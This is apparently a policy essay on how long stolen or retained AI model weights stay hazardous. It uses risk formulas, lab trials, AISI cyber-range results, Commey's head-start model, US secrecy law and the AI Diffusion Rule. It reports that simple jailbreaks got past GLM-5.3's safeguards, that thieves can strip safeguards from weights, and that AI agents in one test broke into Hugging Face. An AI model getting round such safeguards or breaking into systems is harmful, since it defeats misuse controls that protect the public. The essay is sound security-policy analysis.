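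Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the idea that one company should keep its own risk acceptable whatever others do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

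For models at the lower biological threshold, Anthropic's list of its own commitments is firmer than the 2025 clause. It says the specifics of the ASL-3 protections may change, but Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time", with no exception for competitors and no end date. The July 2026 version keeps the same wording.

The new policy still allows arguments from marginal risk. If the danger from the whole industry is high and such an argument is a major part of the decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic must also publish an analysis of competitors' models and safeguards. The policy doesn't specify whether this procedure would apply to storing an old model less securely. Anthropic promises to describe noteworthy changes in its protections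 in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, so outsiders might learn of a downgrade only after it happens.

The company can also change the policy. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, including the one that removed more insiders from the scope of ASL-3. A thief could keep a copy of Opus 4 for decades, and every revision in that time must include the promise to guard the original.

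### Why the hazard can grow after release

A simple formula helps separate the changes that raise the hazard from those that lower it. Let N be the number of people each year who would try to use the weights for an attack and could run the model. Let p be their chance of success with the model, q their chance with the best substitute they can get, and s the share of otherwise successful attacks that society's defences stop. The weights then cause N × (p − q) × (1 − s) extra attacks each year.

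The numbers in the table are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are far higher than any realistic estimate.

| Situation | N | p | q | s | Extra attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the theft | 10 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Five years later, with better tools and cheaper hardware | 40 | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0.8 |
| The same, but defences stop half the attacks | 40 | 3% | 1% | 50% | 0.4 |
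| The same, but an open-weight model is nearly as good | 40 | 3% | 2.9% | 0% | 0.04 |

In the second row, the hazard from the same weights file has grown eightfold. The hazard first rises soon after the theft, when the thief removes the safeguards. Anthropic had this weakness in mind when it wrote that a model with published weights might be unable to pass its tests for resistance to misuse.

Better tools raise p more gradually. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in AI to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and some of these work on old weights. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model search, use other programs and check its own work, also works on old weights. A thief who got vague answers in the first year might get a usable plan from the same weights several years later.

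The 2025 policy allows for this. Anthropic calls for a new full assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities, including for existing models if needed. Its tests also leave a margin in case someone steals a model in the months after testing and improves it past the threshold. Anthropic admits that estimating such future effects is very difficult. Because the margin is meant to cover months, it is a poor guide to what a stolen copy could do after ten years.

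Cheaper hardware and more widespread skills raise N. A model that needs a rack of expensive chips today may later run on equipment that a small group can buy or rent without attracting attention. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time they can commit. Cheaper chips reduce the money and infrastructure attackers need, and simpler software reduces the technical sophistication they need. N can therefore rise even if no more people want to cause harm.

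But someone able to buy the hardware and build the scaffolding could also use both with a newer open-weight model, so better tools usually raise q along with p. The hazard from the old weights grows only while they remain better for the attacker's purpose than anything freely available.

### Why the hazard can shrink

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening lowers the hazard from every model, including stolen ones, because an attacker with a model's advice still has to obtain physical material. But a determined buyer will look for a supplier that doesn't check, so screening by most companies protects less well than screening by nearly all of them.

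Vaccines, treatments and early detection of outbreaks reduce the harm from attacks that succeed and may make some attacks pointless. They take years to develop and stockpile, and they work best against threats that health authorities have already identified. Nobody can vaccinate a population as quickly as a software maker can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" when it set the threshold, which helps explain why its policy sets no end date for the protections.

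Equally capable open-weight models also lower the marginal hazard, as the last row of the table shows. Under the 2023 comparison, q stays at 1% and the old weights still account for 0.8 attacks a year, so a developer using that comparison would keep guarding them. The 2023 comparison is better for judging how much danger AI developers have created together, but the open-weight model is the right baseline for deciding how to store one set of weights.

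A substitute for Opus 4 has to match it in biology. General scores cannot show this, because a developer could match Opus 4 at programming and mathematics while leaving dangerous biology out of its model's training data. Some evidence suggests that the gap in biology between open-weight and closed models was already small in 2025. In tests that OpenAI ran before publishing gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, as Zhang reports, and other leading open-weight models did about as well.

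### What a laboratory trial found

Tests of knowledge don't measure whether a novice can do the work. Hong and colleagues examined this in a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to carry out a series of biology tasks either with help from AI models of mid-2025 or with only the internet. The main measure was completion of the core series, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) achieved in the AI group and 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

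The trial therefore found no evidence that AI helped novices complete the whole series. But it had only nine successes, too few to rule out a large effect. By a standard approximation, AI could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or nearly tripled it. The low rates in both groups fit Anthropic's description of the work as skilled and prone to failure.

Pooling the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with an interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help). Small differences on single tasks could matter in a long project. If someone had to succeed at three independent tasks, a 1.4-fold improvement on each would make overall success 2.7 times as likely, and a 2.62-fold improvement would make it 18 times as likely, provided the starting chances were low enough to rise that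 much. The completion rates in the trial do not support an increase that large.

These results bear most directly on models of Opus 4's generation. They suggest that Anthropic was more likely being cautious than responding to a danger already present, and they would be relevant evidence for any later conclusion that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But the novices used the tools of 2025 and worked for a summer, while Anthropic's threshold allows attackers up to a year.

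The trial cannot show how much the models of 2026 help, since they can carry out longer tasks with less supervision and people have had more practice using them. It also cannot show how much a copy of Opus 4 would help with the scaffolding of 2030. Researchers could begin to measure how much the hazard from old weights grows with age by repeating the trial with the same mid-2025 models and newer tools.

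## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: protection that buys time for defenders

Unlike the human body, software can be repaired by its makers, which affects how long weights need guarding. Once they fix a flaw and users install the fix, attacks that rely on it stop working, however good the attacker's AI model is. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers, and each gave defenders the full hacking ability first so that they could fix flaws before criminals had anything similar. This only works if the weights stay secret, because a thief with a copy could start looking for the same flaws on the same day.

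### Who got access first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only through a programme for defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

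Anthropic described the purpose as giving defenders a head start. It expected other developers to have equally capable models before long, and Willison (2026) quotes its warning that such models might spread "beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

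GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed it as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires its strictest safeguards. A model is at that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a stated goal.

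Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the set of known Chrome flaws that AISI and CAISI used in their joint test of Kimi K3. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second set of 20 that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

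Anthropic had held back a whole model, whereas OpenAI planned to hold back only Astra's advanced hacking ability. Ordinary customers would get Astra with safeguards against advanced hacking requests, and a small group of testers would get the full version. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and people who protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. It planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In August, days after delaying Astra, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with looser limits on hacking work, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

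OpenAI wanted time for defenders and for its own work. ITPro quotes its warning that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare". The company also delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its protections against malicious users and against the model taking unauthorised actions. In July, AI agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Filters on the public service don't apply to a stolen copy, so the time spent on them gave no protection against theft.

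Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Daniel Commey recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* how Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July break-in with commercial models. The services blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

### How close open-weight models had come by late 2026

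AISI's "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 machines, with a route deliberately built through them and no defenders. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three.

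Open-weight models were not far behind. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. The best American model had by then completed the attack in seven of ten attempts.

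Ten attempts are too few to rank models by successes alone. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in about 15% of such tests, so Kimi K3's single success does not clearly distinguish it from the first Mythos Preview. The average step is more informative, and by that measure Kimi K3 was well behind July's leading models.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came out in August, too late for that test, but other results place it closer to Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 also completed three of 13 attack scenarios run by Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression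 eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

Results from a November test by the company Vals suggest the same. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on simulated company networks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's restricted model for defenders, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

By late 2026, anyone could download a model that wrote exploits (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview had in April, and another that occasionally finished AISI's range. Neither result shows that an open-weight model could finish the range as reliably as the later version of Mythos Preview.

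The closed models had improved in the meantime. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had not planted an attack route through this network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models started with a network connection but no passwords. They devised their own techniques and built and repaired tools until they had the administrator's credentials for the research department's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

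AISI cautioned that the network had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching, and that one Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result better indicates what a thief could do with the weights than what a customer could do. On this evidence, the weights of Mythos Preview would have been much less useful to a criminal in December than in April, while Astra's would still have offered a large advantage over anything available for free.

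### Why hacking hazard can fall, and where it stops falling

A stolen copy of Mythos Preview is dangerous because it can find software flaws. If defenders have already used the model to find and fix flaws in the same software, the thief will mostly rediscover those same flaws. In the formula used for Claude Opus 4, these fixes raise s, the share of otherwise successful attacks that defences stop.

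But s may never get close to 100%, because some owners never install the fix. Suppose a fifth of the computers with a certain flaw never get the fix, and the number of others still waiting for it halves each month. After six months 21% of the computers are still open to attack, and after a year 20%. The hazard from that flaw falls quickly and then levels off, so a thief who kept the weights for ten years could still use the flaw to attack the remaining fifth.

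These numbers are invented, but real systems do go unrepaired. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to fix flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of this advice was new, which suggests that many organisations had not been following it. OpenAI points to open-source code as another weak spot, because it underpins an estimated 70 to 90% of modern software and small teams with little time or money maintain many of the critical projects. Anthropic's figure of 10,000 flaws counts those its partners found, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it.

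Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) measured this "patch gap" in Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, publishes code changes before shipping them to users. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 search these changes for security fixes and work backwards to the flaws. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built a web page that could read files on any visitor's computer, and it did this for six recent releases. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop (*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox*, 2026). A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

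In Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one to make a working attack. According to Kumari, this took eight hours and $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. A programme that produces thousands of fixes therefore also gives attackers thousands of clues, and its value depends heavily on how fast the fixes reach users.

Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws. An old copy of Mythos Preview could search software written in 2029 for flaws, and it would find few only if the software's makers had already searched with something at least as good. The hazard from old weights therefore stays low only while defenders keep using strong models routinely.

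Some people think the danger was overstated from the start. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had got out in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that, more than a month later, there was little public sign of unusual harm. A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous, and he now expects an expensive change in how the industry handles software. He also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since a hacker with the Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a page containing it.

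The release of GLM-5.3 doesn't show what a leak in April would have done, because by the time it came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for about four months. September was fairly quiet, which could mean that the danger was small or that the head start worked.

### The race in Commey's model

Commey's model treats the head start as a race between two random times. One is how long attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route, and the other is how long defenders with early access take to deploy their protection. The developer publishes the weights at the end of a window of length τ. The head start succeeds if defenders finish before the window closes and before attackers have a substitute.

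Commey assumes that both times are exponentially distributed, so the chance of either event happening in the next week, if it hasn't happened yet, is the same however long it has been. Attackers get a substitute at a rate of λ per year, so their average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that they are still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). Defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, so their average time is 1/μ years.

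The chance that defenders finish in a short interval around time t is μe^(−μt) multiplied by the length of the interval. Multiplying this by e^(−λt) gives the chance that they finish then and that attackers still have nothing. Adding up all such intervals from the start to the end of the window gives the chance that the head start succeeds:

μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

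The first case in the table uses Commey's baseline rates. The second keeps the defenders' speed but has attackers wait five months on average, which is within the range AISI found when it measured open-weight models as four to seven months behind at hacking. The third is Commey's example of a window that looks long but achieves little.

| Defenders' rate μ (average time) | Attackers' rate λ (average wait) | Window τ | Chance defenders finish first |
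|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (5 months) | 0.95 (13 months) | 1 year | 0.70 |
| 2.5 (5 months) | 2.4 (5 months) | 6 months | 0.47 |
| 0.5 (2 years) | 4 (3 months) | 1 year | 0.11 |

Lengthening the window helps much less than speeding up the defenders. In the second case, doubling the window to a year raises the chance of success from 0.47 to 0.51, and a longer window would not raise it further. Doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 0.66. In the third case, even an endless window gives only a one in nine chance. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to having an endless window than a fixed one, because they widened access to models running on servers and kept the weights private. Their head start ends when someone else publishes an equivalent model.

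Weight security affects the chance of success through λ, which is the sum of the rates at which substitutes arrive by each route, such as independent development, theft or a foreign release. Suppose careless storage adds a theft route with an average wait of a year, which adds 1 to λ. The chance of success then drops from 0.70 to 0.56 in the first case and from 0.47 to 0.40 in the second. Security matters less when free substitutes are coming soon anyway, but a developer has to decide on its security before it knows how soon they will come.

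The exponential assumption fits theft better than it fits open-weight releases, because a theft could happen in any week, but followers usually need months to catch up. In the second case, the model implies an 18% chance that attackers have a substitute within the first month, which is hard to reconcile with the measured lags. If the substitute arrived exactly five months after the start, defenders would finish first with probability about 0.65, not 0.47. The release of a strong open-weight model is also a shock that hits everyone at once. Commey calls the exponential form a convenient benchmark and acknowledges that it rules out such shocks.

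The calculation also describes a single representative deployment. Commey leaves out faulty fixes, uneven uptake and leaks from the selected defenders themselves.

### Who gains most when the weights come out

States and rich criminal groups have several routes to a substitute. Opportunistic attackers, such as a small gang with little money or skill, may have none until somebody publishes a model. This matters because publication adds more for an attacker who is less likely to find a substitute. In Commey's formula, publishing a model worth q to an attacker adds q·e^(−λt) to the value the attacker can expect to have after t years, where e^(−λt) is the chance that the attacker would otherwise still have no substitute.

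When λ is 2.4, an attacker has a 91% chance of having a substitute within a year, so publication adds 9% of the model's full worth. When λ is 0.95, it adds 39%. An attacker with almost no routes to a substitute has a λ close to zero, so e^(−λt) is close to one and publication adds nearly all of q. A thief who posted the weights online would give that attacker the same gain.

Protecting the weights of Mythos Preview became less useful when GLM-5.3 came out, because a gang could then get most of the same help with building exploits for free. Astra had no comparable free alternative in AISI's December results.

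Safeguards on a published model may still deter some opportunistic attackers, even though skilled ones can remove them. Commey's baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. That figure looks too high for at least one model, GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

### How much depends on the assumptions

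Commey then compares four policies by adding up their estimated benefits and harms over time: keeping control of the model indefinitely, giving defenders a window before publishing it, publishing at once with safeguards, and publishing at once with almost none. Under the baseline assumptions, the defender window scores best, and publishing at once with safeguards scores only slightly worse. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading that as a recommendation because the calculation capped the window at two years and the result was close to that limit.

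The ranking changes easily with the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the two sides' speeds, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness. With the middle set of ranges, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of combinations, the defenders' window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publishing almost without safeguards in 6.8%. Narrower ranges cut permanent control to 7.7%, and wider ones raised it to 32.3%, close to the 33.4% for publishing with safeguards. These percentages count how often each policy was best among the combinations Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right.

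The assumed benefits of openness and the severity of opportunistic misuse affect the result more than attackers' speed does. The share of combinations that favour permanent control falls from 25.3% to 12.9% as attackers' speed goes from the slowest quarter of its middle range to the fastest. It falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of openness rise, and climbs from 2.5% to 38.2% as opportunistic misuse gets worse. Someone who expects many small-time attackers will therefore usually favour control, and someone who sees large benefits in open models will usually favour publishing, even if they agree about the lag.

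Commey describes the inputs as illustrative and estimates none of them from data. Nobody has measured how much harm would come from attackers who could act only if the model were publicly released, or how long defenders take to get working protection in place once they have access to a model. The Glasswing partners could help measure that delay by reporting how long their fixes took to reach users.

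## How US secrecy law sets end dates, and why weapons knowledge is an exception

An executive order sets an end date for most US national secrets. Information about making nuclear weapons falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which sets no end date, so it stays secret until an official decides to release it.

### Ordinary secrets expire unless an agency objects

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the general rules (Information Security Oversight Office, *Classified National Security Information*, 2009). An official who classifies information must choose a date or event that will end its secrecy. If the official can't name one, the secrecy lasts 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough.

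By default, classified records of permanent historical value lose their classification on 31 December of the year they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. An agency that wants to keep something secret for longer must normally explain why to an interagency panel at least a year beforehand and propose a new date or an "independently verifiable event" for ending the secrecy, and the panel can refuse.

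The order lists nine grounds for an exemption, and several apply only while the secret is current. For example, an agency can withhold information whose release would impair the use of "state-of-the-art technology" in an American weapon, or reveal war plans still in effect or current weaknesses in important systems. The ground for weapons of mass destruction covers information that "would assist in the development, production, or use of weapons of mass destruction", however old. The order therefore treats military advantage differently from weapons danger, and an AI developer has to distinguish strategic value from misuse hazard in a similar way.

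| Age of the record | What happens by default | What an agency can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Secrecy ends if the official set no other date | Information that the official marked for up to 25 years |
| 25 years | Automatic release | Information under the nine grounds, including anything that would assist a weapons programme |
| 50 years | Automatic release of exempted records | Identities of human sources, key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, and other information in extraordinary cases |
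| 75 years | Automatic release of what remains | Specific information, if the panel approves |

Weapons information gets closer scrutiny as it ages, because the exemption narrows from any information that would help someone make or use the weapons to key design concepts only. *21st Century Government*, a White House summary of the order, calls it the first to establish that no record may stay classified indefinitely.

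These periods would suit AI models badly. If GPT-4's weights were a government record from 2023, they would come up for release at the end of 2048, more than 24 years after open-weight models caught up. It would work better to end protection when an equally capable open-weight model appears, which outsiders can check. The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 also relied on a comparison with open-weight models.

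The order requires anyone who writes a document from several classified sources to give it the longest period of secrecy among them. Weights can likewise need protection both to keep a lead over rivals and to prevent misuse, so protection should last until the later of the two end dates. The order also forbids officials from keeping information classified to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment. AI companies have no such restriction and have commercial reasons to keep their weights secret, so a company's refusal to publish an old model is weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

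### Restricted Data has no end date

The Atomic Energy Act's category of secrets, Restricted Data, covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. govinfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the part of the federal code that contains the Act, requires a continuous review to identify information that officials can release "without undue risk to the common defense and security", but sets no deadline for identifying any.

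Under the Energy Department's regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code, no date or event automatically ends the secrecy of Restricted Data. Declassification takes "positive action by an authorized person". The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which introduced the current version of these rules, gives the sensitivity of the information as the reason. The department reviews its classification guides at least every five years. It presumes that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are secret "whether in the active stockpile or retired". A retired design could still be very useful to someone who has no nuclear weapons.

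Officials weigh seven criteria when they classify new information, and the same seven when they consider releasing it:

1. whether it is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable observers, that secrecy would make the classification system less credible
2. whether publication would help others counter American weapons
3. whether it would significantly assist potential adversaries in developing or improving nuclear weapons
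4. whether it would help terrorists build a weapon or use nuclear material in an attack
5. whether it would harm foreign relations
6. whether it would benefit the public, including through education, debate and economic growth
7. whether it would make a government programme cheaper or more acceptable to the public.

The first criterion is based on the concern that people stop taking secrecy seriously when officials guard what everyone knows, not on a claim that publication elsewhere makes information harmless. The third and fourth criteria address added danger separately for states and terrorists, so a fact could pass the test for one group and fail it for the other. Officials also have to consider the benefits of openness, which Anthropic's security standard for Claude Opus 4 does not mention.

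Secrecy law also settles doubt in favor of openness, whereas AI developers settle it in favor of protection. The department cannot classify a new piece of nuclear information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so, and the executive order has the same rule for other secrets. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger protection because it could not rule out that the model needed it. The difference makes sense because government secrecy keeps citizens from knowing things they may have a right to know, whereas a company that over-protects its weights mostly inconveniences itself and its engineers, at least while it sells access to the model.

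The executive order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. Under the Act, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can also classify nuclear information that a private person generated without any government contract. So US law has a precedent for imposing secrecy on something a company made itself, though only in the nuclear field.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

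In February 1979 The Progressive, a small political magazine, sent the Energy Department an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The department found that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and on 9 March the government obtained a temporary court order stopping publication.

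The magazine argued that Morland had used only public information. One of its experts, who was on the editorial board of a nuclear fusion journal, swore that someone with "an unexceptional knowledge of physics" could deduce the basic principles from widely available material (his statement is reprinted in Opinion Archives' *The United States vs. The Progressive*). The government conceded that some of the facts were public but said that nobody had published the core of the article, and that the danger came from bringing the concepts together. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had written publicly about the hydrogen bomb, supported the government.

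The judge sided with the government on 26 March, and his reasons in Warren (1979), *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, were mostly about time. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by steering it away from dead ends, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and resourceful scientists. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s whose equation for a chain reaction left out an elementary step, an oversight that no other nuclear physicist caught for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American one, which suggested to him that the information was harder to get than the magazine claimed.

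Warren's argument was about marginal hazard, the danger the article added to what a reader could already find. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which a later court could repair, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. He called this the "disparity of risk" and issued the injunction, though he knew of no earlier case of an American court restraining a publication in this way.

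The secret did not last. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed it. According to MTSU's site on First Amendment cases, the Energy Department classified the letter and seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator, which a Madison newspaper, the Press Connection, printed in full on 16 September. The Justice Department dropped its case the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported, and Morland's article appeared in November.

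The government had delayed the article by a little over six months before giving up. The attempt to stop it probably also drew attention to the secret, because *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account from Opinion Archives, describes nuclear "hobbyists" who set out to prove that it was no secret at all. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time, says government experts believed that people had leaked material from the secret court filings, which could also explain Hansen's success. So the case does not settle whether an outsider could have worked out the design from public sources alone. It does show that the government saw no point in suppressing the article once the secret had reached thousands of readers elsewhere.

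The courts never reached a final judgment on whether Warren was right. The Seventh Circuit's entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the case on 1 October.

### What happens to a secret after it leaks

Dropping a lawsuit does not declassify anything. Under the Energy Department's present rules, Restricted Data stays classified after an unauthorised release, though officials will consider declassifying it if the release is authoritative or credible enough. In the meantime, people with access to the secrets may not comment on the published material, because confirming that a claim is accurate can do more damage than the original publication.

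This makes sense for a bomb design, because a reader of a leaked design cannot easily tell whether it is right, and a country that followed a wrong one might waste years. Official silence preserves some of that uncertainty. But someone who downloads leaked weights said to be a well-known model can check them within an hour by running the model and comparing its answers with the public service's answers to the same questions. Refusing to comment therefore gains the developer almost nothing and leaves the public without a warning.

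Secrecy law also treats release as nearly final. The executive order lets an agency reclassify information it has properly released only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. A developer could not meet that condition for weights that strangers have downloaded.

### Where weights differ from a weapon design

A country that obtains a leaked bomb design still has most of the work to do. It needs nuclear material, factories and skilled people, and other governments can watch for all of these. Someone with stolen weights needs only computers, which they can rent, and the model supplies some of the skill. A model can carry out an entire hacking operation, which needs no scarce material, but a biological attack still requires the attacker to do laboratory work. A biology-capable model is therefore closer to a bomb design than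 a hacking model is, although it can also answer questions and correct its user's mistakes.

The missing barriers are a reason to guard weights more carefully than a weapon design of similar danger. But a better open-weight model makes old weights less dangerous, and weapon designs don't become less dangerous in this way. A retired warhead's design would still produce the same explosion, and the better designs that replaced it are also secret, so outsiders can't use them instead.

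The Energy Department's first criterion would therefore give the wrong answer if applied literally to weights. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's weights, so by that test they are as secret as they were in 2023, and a rule that protected them until they became public might protect them forever. A better test is whether the public can already get the same help from another model. For a bomb design, the two tests give nearly the same answer, because the help comes from the information itself.

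Scientific secrets are also easier to rediscover than weights. Warren mentioned the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. Nobody can deduce a model's weights from its answers in this way. A rival can train another model, perhaps partly on those answers, but it will have different weights. The file is also too big to memorise or put in a letter. A company therefore has a better chance of keeping old weights secret for decades than the government had with the principle of the hydrogen bomb.

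Training methods are much more like the hydrogen bomb secret than weights are, because they can spread by word of mouth and outlast the models they produce. If a government borrowed the rules for Restricted Data, they would suit these methods better than weights.

Once an agency declassifies a record, the order no longer keeps the public from reading it, though other laws may. But a developer that stops guarding a model at SL4 can still keep the weights private at SL3. The closest equivalent in secrecy law is downgrading, in which an official lowers a document's classification, for example from Top Secret to Secret, without releasing it.

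The Energy Department's five-year review suits a field where old designs stay dangerous and substitutes arrive slowly. Open-weight models caught up with GPT-4, and with much of Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, in far less than five years, so a developer that reviewed its old models every five years would spend most of that time guarding some of them unnecessarily. A review every few months would catch these changes but would also give the company more chances to lower its protection by mistake.

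## The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025: export control that lapses as open models improve

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, imposed the first US export control on model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule had no expiry date or schedule of reviews, but control of a closed model would end when someone released a better open model. The bureau, which is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports with both civilian and military uses, abandoned the rule four months later under President Trump, two days before exporters had to start complying.

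### What needed a licence

The rule added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled exports, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, nearly five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing data did not. The bureau judged training compute a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not control the weights of models trained with less compute because companies already stored copies around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected models trained with 10^26 operations to make dangerous work significantly easier.

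The control applied to sending a copy of the weights abroad. Foreign customers could still use a model through the developer's servers, because the rule put no new restrictions on such services. It also required no licence for weights that stayed in the United States, so it did little to prevent theft from US data centres. The requirements for weights going abroad depended on who would hold them and where.

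| Who would hold the weights | Where | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A company based in the US or one of 18 listed partners, such as Britain or Japan | Anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China | No licence, if the holder meets security conditions |
| A company based in another country, such as Brazil | Its own country | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
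| Any company | China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Licence, with a presumption of denial |

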